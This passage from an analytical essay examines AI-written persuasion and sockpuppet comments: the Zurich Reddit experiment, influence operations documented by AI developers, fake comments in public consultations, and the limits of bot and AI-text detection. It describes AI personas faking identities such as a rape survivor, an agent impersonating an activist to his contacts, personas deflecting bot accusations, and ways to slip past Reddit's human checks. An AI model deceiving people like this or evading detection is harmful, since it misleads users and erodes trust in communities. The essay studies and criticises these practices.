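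Length may account for more of the contrast. A comment of 226 words has more room for a statistic, a concession and an anecdote than a comment of 50. Dönmez and Falenska therefore adjusted for length, but Jaidka and Ahmed report unadjusted percentages. Still, three-quarters is a striking figure, because no forum rule requires commenters to cite research. It is also consistent with the British finding that models persuade best when they present many facts.

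The most troubling figure is the 43% of comments that claimed an identity. It is also the easiest to interpret, because a language model has never been a lawyer, a veteran or a husband. If Llama labelled the comments correctly, every one of those claims was false. The two researchers checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. They also report that 46% of comments referred to an identity of the poster or others, but this category is looser and includes a comment about mental health diagnoses that merely mentioned teenagers.

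The accounts often used details of their invented lives as evidence. Llama classified 44% of comments as appealing to vivid cases as a sign of how common something is. One account said that it worked in tech and had met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts. A human commenter could have met such workers, but a bot could not. Readers have no way to check such a story, whereas they can look up a study that a bot cites.

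### How close this comes to concern trolling

Some of the comments look very much like the work of a concern troll. The supposed shelter worker complained that painting whole groups with a broad brush was exactly what progressivism should oppose, then warned that talk of "men vs women" hurts the most vulnerable. The comment sounds like a worried insider telling a movement that it is harming the people it wants to help. The persona of a Black man who objected to Black Lives Matter similarly gave the criticism more standing than it would have had from an anonymous stranger. The bots used a false identity in 43% of comments and made a concession in 73%. Those two tactics were most of what Charles Bass's aide needed when he posed as a supporter of Bass's opponent.

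Unlike a concern troll, who works against one side, these bots argued against whatever a poster believed, so they could have attacked a movement in one thread and defended it in the next. An operator who wanted to weaken that movement could have the bots reply only to its supporters.

Most false identities in the archive were probably also less clear cases of concern trolling than the shelter worker's. Falsely claiming to be a doctor in a discussion of medicine is dishonest, but it is concern trolling only if the commenter also poses as an ally. Jaidka and Ahmed's published counts do not separate concern trolling from other false identities, so 43% is best read as an upper limit on concern trolling. A proper count would need a label for comments that claim to share the poster's cause and then advise the poster to give it up.

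Jaidka and Ahmed did not code for sealioning, and their archive could hardly have contained much of it. The 1,532 comments came from 1,515 threads, so at most 17 were further comments in the same thread. The disclosed total includes another 251 comments that may have been follow-ups, but the bots usually posted one long argument and left, whereas someone who is sealioning writes short replies and keeps the exchange going. The experiment is therefore evidence about false identities and persuasive argument, but not about whether a model could wear Ines out.

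The bots argued in bad faith. They posed as people with a stake in the question, while the researchers behind them wanted to measure how often the comments changed strangers' minds. Munger calls the comments "bullshit" rather than lies, because the text meant nothing until the researchers posted it where readers would take it for someone's testimony. On this view, the operator is to blame even for sentences no human wrote.

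### Who noticed

The researchers write in their draft that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments" during the experiment. They take this as a hint that AI-run accounts could blend into online communities.

Reddit restricted most of the accounts without any help from the forum's moderators. The researchers said they had used 34 accounts and that Reddit's spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of them (62%), according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's reporting. A shadowban hides an account's comments from other users without telling the account holder. In *META*, the moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed 13 accounts that were still active when they announced the experiment, and noted that Reddit had already removed others.

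The 13 surviving accounts probably earned most of the 137 deltas. An even split across all 34 accounts would give each about four, but Jaidka and Ahmed cite publicly reported totals of between six and 12 per account. If the survivors had earned all the deltas, they would have averaged between ten and 11. The spam filters may have reacted to how the other accounts behaved, so the restrictions don't prove that Reddit recognised the writing as a model's.

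Logan MacGregor, a user who later became a moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that he had identified one of the accounts as a bot while the experiment was running. He first thought it was part of a foreign government's disinformation campaign, but its comments didn't fit that explanation. He did not report the account, and regretted this when he learned what it was. The researchers' statement may therefore be literally true, but it shows only that users didn't report any suspicions.

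When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure users that discussing its fake accounts there would not break the forum's rules, so users may have hesitated to voice suspicions about the accounts earlier. The researchers' plan also made exposure less likely. Munger quotes a passage that told reviewers to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated and to discard the post, which would have removed the most revealing comments from both the forum and the data.

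### Disclosure and withdrawal

The researchers first told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, in a message they described as a disclosure step in an approved study. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that asking users first would have made the study impossible.

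The moderators complained to the university and asked for a public apology, a review of how the study had won approval, and a commitment not to publish. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their original application to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The commission replied that it had issued the principal investigator a formal warning and would be stricter in future. But it had no power to stop publication, and the university considered the study's insights important and its risks minimal. The moderators waited for this answer before telling the forum's users about the study on 26 April.

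Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the remaining accounts and prepared legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then said that its ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers had not followed all of it. They decided not to publish. Retraction Watch, which kept a copy of their draft, reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that they had withdrawn public access to it by 30 April. The researchers later apologised to the forum. One of them told a colleague that the team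 was receiving dozens of death threats.

The researchers had two main defences, and only the second is any good. The first, which they gave to users, was that a person had reviewed every comment and that none advocated a harmful position, but The Decoder found an account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The second is that people warned in advance would not have behaved as they do with a malicious account they haven't identified. But this would justify hiding the experiment from individual posters more than from the moderators, who told users that they would have refused permission. It also doesn't explain why a bot had to pose as a rape survivor.

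The researchers and the university mostly weighed the risk to individuals, while the critics worried more about the forum. Munger mainly objects that the researchers exploited one of the few places online that still support genuine persuasion, a forum its members had built for good-faith argument. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research extends the concern to the marginalised groups whose members the bots had impersonated. A real survivor who posts on the forum may now face readers who suspect the post came from a bot.

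The exhaustion view predicts this damage, which doesn't depend on the delta rates being right. The evidence is mostly testimony, such as MacGregor's account of collective outrage and the angry comments under the announcement. The anger came after the disclosure, so it shouldn't be treated as an effect of reading the AI comments, which had received more than 20,000 upvotes. Researchers could measure the lasting harm from public records by checking whether regular members posted less or awarded fewer deltas after 26 April 2025, and whether users on similar forums did the same.

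## AI commenters in influence campaigns, elections and public consultations

The Zurich researchers eventually disclosed their bots, but companies and governments that run such accounts for political ends seldom do, so most of the public evidence comes from the developers of the models they used. Many of the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have published include machine-written comments, but real people replied to very few of those comments. The campaigns that spread furthest relied on radio stations, paid influencers or forged documents.

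### The Breakout Scale

Both companies grade campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories depend on where the content travels:

1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms, or spreads to several communities on one platform, but not both.
3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
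4. News outlets beyond social media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It brings about a policy response or some other concrete action, or a call for violence.

The scale suits propaganda, which needs an audience, but it is a poor measure of sealioning. If Graham's questions drove Ines and every other regular off the town forum, the campaign would still be in Category One because nothing would have spread beyond the forum. A low grade therefore supports the attention view of a campaign but is little evidence against the exhaustion view.

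### Comments that few people answered

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered five campaigns, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. None rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). One of the Russian networks, which OpenAI called Bad Grammar, generated replies to particular Telegram posts. According to an article reposted by Vulners, the network's operators wrote comments for personas on both sides of American politics. The Decoder reported that some campaigns also used the models to reply to the campaigns' own posts, to create the appearance of interest.

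Nimmo explained in a Michigan Public (2024) article that AI helps with volume and translation but not with distribution. An operator still has to put the text in front of people in a way that seems credible.

A marketing company in the Philippines, Comm&Sense Inc, tried to reach people by commenting where they were already reading. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes how the company had ChatGPT analyse posts about President Marcos, suggest themes for replies, and write comments of up to ten words on each theme. Most of the comments praised Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte. The company's accounts posted thousands of these comments, some under videos from its own TikTok channels and others under mainstream news reports on Facebook. None of the comments OpenAI found drew more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most drew none.

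Likes are an odd measure of this campaign's success because, according to its prompts, the aim on Facebook was to inundate the comment sections. A flood of slogans could drive readers out of a thread without getting any likes. OpenAI judged that the flooding had succeeded only partly, at best, but nobody measured whether other people commented less.

OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a network from China that staged whole conversations, with one account posting a comment and others replying. The operators generated dozens of comments criticising *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, then a long article claiming that the game had met with a backlash.

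The same network wrote comments both for and against the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. OpenAI does not explain why. The operators may have wanted to start an argument, or to make the accounts look like a normal mix of people. Two of the network's TikTok videos received a combined 25,000 likes, which would put the campaign at the low end of Category Three if the likes were real. OpenAI advised caution about the likes because the network had written many of the comments itself. On Reddit, one post got 44 upvotes and two others were blocked or removed.

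Later comment campaigns did no better. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that posted short comments on American technology policy. A user who OpenAI thought was likely in China called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with criticism. The comments stayed in Category One. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that an Iranian campaign OpenAI exposed in October 2026 produced batches of political comments in English and Persian, which also attracted few views or replies.

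### Personas that talk back

Anthropic's March 2025 threat report describes the first documented case of a model managing personas at some length. A commercial service ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients with different politics. Its operators used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write for each persona and to decide when it should comment, like or share. They also had the personas respond with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

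This is close to the second level of Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues' ladder, in which people direct a set of invented identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) links the service to an actor OpenAI had banned from its own products in 2024, so adding the two companies' cases together would count some operators twice.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence campaigns. In one, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, cloned an activist's Telegram account. They had a Claude-based agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise that it wasn't him. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to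 build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

Of all the published cases, this one most resembles the persuasion experiments, because a model talked with one person at a time. Unlike the experimental chatbots, it also benefited from the trust that the contacts already placed in a friend. Anthropic put the campaign in Category Two because its public material stayed within the group's own media and amplifier accounts. That rating does not reflect what happened in the private chats. Nobody has measured whether the contacts changed their minds, and confiding in an impostor can harm a person in Iran in ways other than changing their opinion.

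Most fake accounts in the 2026 report did something simpler:

| Operator | What the model did | Size | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Wrote and slanted articles for fake news sites, which other accounts promoted | About 70 sites and over 250 commenting accounts | Category Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Built software to run fake accounts and target Malaysian voters | About 1,000 accounts | Category Two |
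| An unidentified Kenyan marketer | Wrote "grassroots" political posts | Batches of 50 | Category One |
| A network linked to UAE officials | Planned and wrote material against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 influencer accounts | Category Three |

These operations are astroturfing, but they involve hardly any debate. LKM had the same news story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences, but its sites never argued with one another. BBS's dashboard included a request for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The Kenyan marketer used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. Such operators want large numbers more than good arguments, so a model that can beat a champion debater is of little use to them.

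### What spread further

OpenAI rated a Russian campaign in Latin America Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators apparently controlled a supposed research centre through a fake persona named Mia Clark. Its local employees seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings. According to Antoniuk, some of their fabrications spread widely enough that fact-checkers investigated them and officials publicly denied them.

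Yet the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that such campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". A Russian-run campaign in the Central African Republic, rated Category Four, had one of the widest audiences in Anthropic's report. It broadcast its stories every day on an FM radio station. In both cases the operators distributed their material by means that a chatbot could not supply.

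None of these grades measures a campaign's effect on the conversation. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, tried to measure that in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which they explain to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories, plants them online and uses influencers to pass them to communities likely to believe them. The team chose 11 stories claiming that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy or his wife had bought luxuries, including a yacht, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

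These stories come with convenient labels. Hardly anyone had used "Cartier" in a post about Zelenskyy before the campaign did, and it is hard to discuss the story without the word. The researchers could therefore count posts on X and calculate

share = (posts mentioning Zelenskyy and the keyword) / (all posts mentioning Zelenskyy),

before and after each story appeared. Beforehand the share was about zero. In the following week it averaged about 8%, so of every 100,000 posts about Zelenskyy, about 8,000 concerned something he had never bought.

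The count includes people who were debunking or mocking the story, so it does not measure belief, and Linvill does not claim that it does. He argues that the campaign aims to change the subject, and that politicians may also mistake what people are talking about for what they think. The team picked stories that were already well documented, which probably left out some that drew little attention, so the 8% is best read as the figure for a fairly successful story.

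Storm-1516 used influencers, not automated commenters, so the study does not show that bots can do the same. But the study's measure would suit bad-faith debate much better than the Breakout Scale does. In the bus lane thread, for example, someone could calculate what share of the comments are still about the bus lane a day after the first question about who owns the land.

### Sockpuppets and the appearance of opinion

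Commercial interests also use political sockpuppets. Tadepalli cites an investigation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that found hundreds of fake accounts opposing American controls on chip exports and arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell to China.

Tadepalli is probably right that one-liners from unknown accounts don't persuade readers, but the accounts may be aimed at politicians and their staff. If Linvill is correct about politicians, a congressional aide who sees hundreds of accounts opposing export controls might conclude that the policy is unpopular without finding any one post convincing. Nobody has shown that this happened, but persuasion experiments wouldn't measure this kind of influence.

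OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans of various backgrounds to criticise data centres. In August, X and OpenAI found that a China-linked bot farm had also spread content against data centres, according to NewsRadio 1000 KTOK's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026). X separately took down a network of 200,000 accounts, but that number is poor evidence of influence because accounts can cost almost nothing and have no followers.

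Exposing these accounts may also hurt the people they imitate. Many Americans object to data centres near their homes because of noise or electricity bills, and supporters of the data centres can now dismiss them as Chinese bots.

### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections were a chance to see AI persuasion at full scale. The best direct evidence is the text-message campaign in which only 1.7% of voters replied, with at most 340 long conversations per 100,000 people texted. On the generous assumption that one in ten of those conversations changed a vote, the campaign would gain up to 34 votes per 100,000 people, which could decide a very close local race but little else.

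Few voters sought out chatbots, either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used one for information about the election.

Tadepalli also argues from the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If AI messages had won people over late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

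The gap between the polls and the result is weak evidence about whether AI persuasion worked. Polls can miss because of who answers them or who turns out to vote, and a four-point miss could easily hide a one-point effect in the other direction. Voters who changed their minds in September would also have told pollsters so by October, so the change would already have been in the final polls. Most of the money went on advertisements, which a model may have helped to make but which cannot reply to voters. For the same reasons, a Republican landslide would not have proved that AI persuasion worked.

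The results make a very large effect unlikely, since campaigns had good reason to copy anything that was clearly winning votes. To detect a small effect, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters its chatbot texted, then survey both the voters it texted and those it didn't after the election. Campaigns have run similar experiments on canvassing for years.

### Comments to government agencies

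Public consultations are a more tempting target than elections. American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. A person arguing online can stop answering a bad-faith debater, but an agency that ignores a serious objection risks losing in court.

People were abusing public consultations before language models could help. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for 8.5 million comments supporting the repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to them. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million opposing it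 under invented names.

Those comments were repetitive, which helped investigators to find them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, tested whether a language model could avoid this repetition. He used GPT-2, a primitive predecessor of today's models, to write 1,001 distinct comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes. He used a script to submit them through the federal website, where they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. Weiss then told the agency which comments to discard, before they could influence its decision, so his study does not show that false comments can change one.

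In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. When the board's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments.

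Three denials are not enough to establish how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and the board members may have voted the same way regardless. Using AI to write a comment is not in itself bad faith. A plumber who opposes the rules and asks a model to put the objection into good English is still expressing their own opinion. The comment becomes astroturfing when the person named on it never agreed to send it.

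Even honest comments can overwhelm an agency if there are enough of them. Reading 20,000 comments at five minutes each would take 1,667 hours, or about ten months of one person's working time. A small model could write them for $11 at the price worked out earlier for a forum reply, or for several times that if they were longer. Staff can group form letters and read the text once, but to be safe they would have to read 20,000 differently worded letters individually, because any one of them might contain an objection that a judge later asks about.

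Agencies have mostly responded by making bulk submission harder. The Medicaid agency added safeguards after Weiss's test, without saying what they were. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended tests to check that commenters are human and software to group duplicates. It also recommended letting people ask agencies to remove or anonymize comments falsely submitted in their names. These measures would have helped most with the 2017 docket. A human check does little against a firm that submits comments under real people's names. Writing to a random sample of those people, as the Californian staff did, can help show whether they agreed to the comments.

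Agencies can also give less weight to the number of comments, because a consultation is not a vote and repeated complaints give officials no new facts or reasons. This does more to protect the decision than to reduce the staff's work, since they still have to check whether each comment repeats an earlier one. It also doesn't help much when the decision-makers are elected, because they have good reason to care how many people object.

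The UAE-linked network in Anthropic's report used the same tactic on an international body. It wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE.

### Would anyone notice a success?

Successful covert campaigns are the ones least likely to appear in a threat report. The simplest way to see how much this matters is with odds:

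new odds = old odds × the chance that a success would have stayed hidden.

If nobody has found an AI comment campaign that changed opinion, that is far stronger evidence about some campaigns than others, depending on how likely a success was to be discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that such a campaign has changed opinion somewhere. If a success had an 80% chance of being discovered, learning that nobody has found one should lower their estimate to 17%. If it had only a 20% chance, their estimate should fall to 44%.

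A campaign that moved national opinion by several points would probably show up in polls, in platforms' data or in rivals' attempts to copy it. No such sign has appeared, which is strong evidence against the more dramatic predictions about AI swarms. But these sources would not reveal a persona that had spent a year making the members of one activist group distrust each other.

Developers also see only part of these campaigns. Anthropic notes that it can often see a campaign while its operators are still building it, but loses sight of it once it goes live. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. ChatGPT refused when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026),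 the same user had ChatGPT edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort, most of which it would otherwise never have seen.

Some biases in the evidence make campaigns look more effective than they are. Anthropic selected the most notable cases it found, so the typical campaign is probably even weaker. Operators also exaggerate to clients and superiors, as BBS may have done with a dashboard that credited its accounts with millions of views. Nor does a lack of likes suggest that a campaign's comments were skilled. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a review of AI-enabled campaigns conducted independently of the AI companies, likewise found some that mass-produced poor material and got minimal engagement.

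The investigators were also looking for things like foreign states, paying clients and large numbers of accounts. Someone using one account and a cheap model to ask Ines about shop takings would match none of these, and his prompts would look much like a student's.

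## Telling AI debaters from people

A forum's moderators can see an account's posts and perhaps some technical records, but not the operator's prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic can sometimes read. From this evidence, moderators may want to work out whether a model wrote the text, whether software runs the account, or whether the participant is arguing in bad faith. These are separate questions, as some invented users of the bus lane thread show.

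| Commenter | Model wrote the text? | Automated account? | Bad faith? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, typing his own questions | No | No | Yes |
| A neighbour who writes in Polish and has a model translate | Yes | No | No |
| An account that posts the bus company's delay notices | No | Yes | No |
| Someone who pastes in ChatGPT's questions to wear Ines down | Yes | No | Yes |
| An operator's forty personas | Yes | Yes | Yes |

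A perfect detector of AI-written text would still flag the Polish neighbour and miss Graham. The person pasting from ChatGPT would get past even a perfect bot detector, which would also flag the delay notices.

### Recognising a model's writing

*Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) summarises controlled studies in which untrained readers did little better than guess at whether text was AI-written. To examine the reasons people give for suspecting AI, the researchers collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they thought contained AI text, and surveyed school and university students in Vermont. The students took neutral, unemotional writing as a sign of AI, while the editors suspected writing that was enthusiastic or promotional. The researchers conclude that people often react to writing that seems wrong for its setting. If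 so, a stiff, formal comment about a bus lane will look suspicious even if a person wrote it. Three editors placed 70% of the Wikipedia tags, so that evidence largely reflects the judgement of a few people.

Software can do much better, at least on the kind of text it was trained on. In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) took 13,498 social and political posts from r/changemyview, all written before today's language models existed. For each post, they compared the most and least upvoted human replies with replies by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, using 301 features of language and 27 of argument quality.

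One of the clearest differences was in the type-token ratio,

number of different words / total number of words.

People's comments had a higher ratio of different words to total words than the models' did. "The bus lane is a lane for the bus", for example, has six different words out of nine, a ratio of 0.67. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so length may explain part of the gap. The models' comments were closer to a textbook's idea of a good argument, with more justification, more explicit respect and a more positive tone. People referred more to others in the discussion and more often asked for a justification.

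A simple classifier that used all these features was right about 99% of the time. The researchers then trained a version on an outside benchmark that covers many kinds of writing and 27 models. It recognised 90% of the machine-written texts but wrongly flagged 25% of the human ones. A more complex detector recognised 97% and wrongly flagged 10%. The machine-written r/changemyview replies also came from old models and a single prompt, so the 99% result is weak evidence that the classifier would catch a current model told to sound like a local bus driver.

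A detector's accuracy can also depend heavily on which model an operator uses. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied two detectors to Reddit comments. One could reliably detect only GPT-4o, and the other only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

Sealioning is probably even harder to detect from text. At seven words, "Do you have a source for that?" is too short for measuring vocabulary, and it contains no argument to grade. Since people asked for justification more often than the models did, a bot instructed to keep asking might even look more human on that feature.

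### Comments with two authors

People and language models write many comments together, so a detector cannot attribute them to a single author. In *Ronaldo's a poser!*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) recruited 39 football fans to debate on a small forum whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo was the better player. The fans could use ChatGPT as much as they liked, but no other outside source.

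Fans debating Messi mixed ChatGPT's words with their own. One posted its summary of Messi's record, followed by a first-hand account of a training session in Hong Kong where Messi had felt unwell. Another asked it for something "very aggressive" and, still unsatisfied, added the words "poor baby Messi". Others removed the bullet points and added slang and emojis. One fan stopped asking ChatGPT for answers when a third debater joined, and then used it only for formatting, grammar and spelling.

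A moderator would probably want to treat these cases differently, but a detector that gives each comment one score can't separate them. The score also wouldn't show who was responsible for the hostility. In this study it was often the people, who found ChatGPT too neutral and pushed it to be ruder. The study can't show how common this kind of writing is, because the researchers supplied the tool and told everyone to argue. But it does show that "human or AI" is a poor way to sort comments, and that a fan can sincerely hold an opinion that ChatGPT helped write.

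### Why a good detector accuses so many people

Suppose that a forum receives 10,000 comments, of which bots wrote 2%, or 200. A detector catches 99% of the bots' comments and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. It flags

200 × 0.99 = 198 comments by bots, and

9,800 × 0.01 = 98 comments by people.

A third of the 296 flagged comments are by people, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. It rarely flags a person's comment, but people wrote 49 times as many comments as language models did.

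The result depends heavily on how common bots are, which a forum seldom knows.

| Comments by bots | Bots' comments caught | People's comments flagged | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 1% | 1,980 | 80 | 4% |
| 2% | 99% | 1% | 198 | 98 | 33% |
| 0.2% | 99% | 1% | 20 | 100 | 83% |
| 2% | 90% | 25% | 180 | 2,450 | 93% |

The last row uses the error rates that Dönmez and colleagues' simple classifier had on the outside benchmark. At those rates, a moderator who removed every flagged comment would delete about 14 human comments for each bot comment.

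A second, equally accurate detector would clear all but one of the 98 people and keep 196 of the bots' comments flagged, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But detectors tend to misjudge the same kinds of writing. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test of 14 detectors that correctly classified 96% of texts by people, but only 76% when such texts had been machine-translated into English. Both detectors might therefore flag the Polish neighbour repeatedly.

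Autistic writers may have a similar problem. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a professor and a student who both faced false accusations of using AI. The student thought her "formulaic" style might be the reason. These individual reports don't show how much more often detectors misjudge autistic people, but they suggest that a 1% average could hide a much higher rate for some users.

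### What accounts do

An account's behaviour may reveal that it is automated even when its text does not. Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University, scored Twitter accounts from 0 (like a person) to 1 (like a bot), using around a thousand features that included an account's contacts and the timing of its posts. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed 834,749 accounts that members of the public had looked up on Botometer between 2020 and 2023. Only 16.5% scored 0.8 or more, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or less.

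Suspicion was more reliable when several people shared it. Among accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, 28.3% had bot-like scores. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22% of these accounts, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts.

Debaters are a hard case for this approach. Among the accounts that many people checked, those that mostly replied had the lowest typical score, 0.48, compared with 0.67 for those that mostly retweeted. Elmas suggests that when many people check a combative account, it usually belongs to a human. That was probably true in 2020, when few bots could argue. But a tool trained on data from those years might classify a language model as human because it quarreled at length with Ines.

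Two other signals are more reliable than the text itself, which is now easy to fake. The first is an account's history, since a new persona has none. However, an operator can buy an account that has one. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) says that brands can do this to plant recommendations. The second signal is coordination, which is visible only when someone compares accounts. For example, forty personas might all arrive within minutes of Ines's comments and follow her to the next thread.

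Comparing accounts can also produce false alarms. Forty real neighbours might turn up together because a residents' group had shared the link. Similar wording doesn't prove that accounts share an operator either. In the football debates, opponents pasted each other's posts into ChatGPT and got back replies that resembled those posts, and the Euro 2016 final came up six times in a single session. Software that looked for repeated content could have mistaken two opponents for one operator.

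### Calling people bots

Users also accuse each other of being bots, often as an insult. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, found more than nine million such accusations in English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022. About 17% of replies containing the word "bot" were accusations before 2017, compared with 46% from 2017 on.

The meaning of "bot" also changed. In the early years, users wrote it in much the same contexts as "software" and "script". Later, the words used most similarly included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and people made the accusation mostly in arguments about politics, Covid and similar subjects. The researchers obtained Botometer scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused. More of these accounts scored as human than as automated, and after 2017 the number of people accusing an account was barely correlated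 with its score (0.08).

Elmas's crowds did somewhat better, perhaps because people who privately look up an account want to know whether it is a bot, while people who call someone a bot in an argument may not care. Neither study can give an exact error rate, because Botometer also makes mistakes. Still, a few accusations are certainly false. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found customer reviews that accused books from 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT existed, of being AI-written. The reviewers seem to have meant that the writing was formulaic. Some of the Vermont students likewise understood "this feels very chatgpt" as an insult rather than a claim that AI wrote the text.

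In the debates described in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, people who knew or suspected that AI was involved judged the arguments more critically. This gives readers some protection from a persuasive bot, but it also leads them to judge a sincere person more critically if they mistake that person for a bot. People interviewed for *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for mental health forums, expected users to start doubting comments that people had written unaided once they knew such a tool existed. Their prediction fits earlier research cited in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), in which suspicion of automation lowered trust whether or not anyone had used AI.

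The accusation is also useful to Graham. By asking "How do we know you're not a bot?", he demands evidence that Ines can hardly provide and invites everyone else to stop listening to her. If she accuses him in return, they will be doing what Assenmacher and colleagues found a large group of Twitter users doing, which was calling each other bots in a loop.

### Reddit's checks

Reddit has tried to distinguish people from software while still allowing some automated accounts, such as one that posts bus delays. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a new policy under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Since 31 March, permitted automated accounts have carried an [App] label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

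Other accounts have to prove that a person runs them only if Reddit suspects otherwise. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) lists unusually fast posting and other technical markers among the triggers. Users can verify themselves with a passkey (a login approved on their own device), Face ID or World ID, a biometric service that Sam Altman co-founded. Reddit restricts accounts that fail. Some countries may require government identification, but Huffman wrote that Reddit only wants to know that the account belongs to a human being, "not who that person is" (quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, 2026).

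The policy mostly addresses whether an account is automated. According to a TechCrunch report reposted on longform.social, writing posts or comments with AI doesn't break Reddit's rules, although individual communities may forbid it. Someone who pastes ChatGPT's questions into replies to Ines would pass the check. An operator might also pass by approving the login on a phone and then handing the account back to the script. A script that asked her only six questions an evening might never trigger a check.

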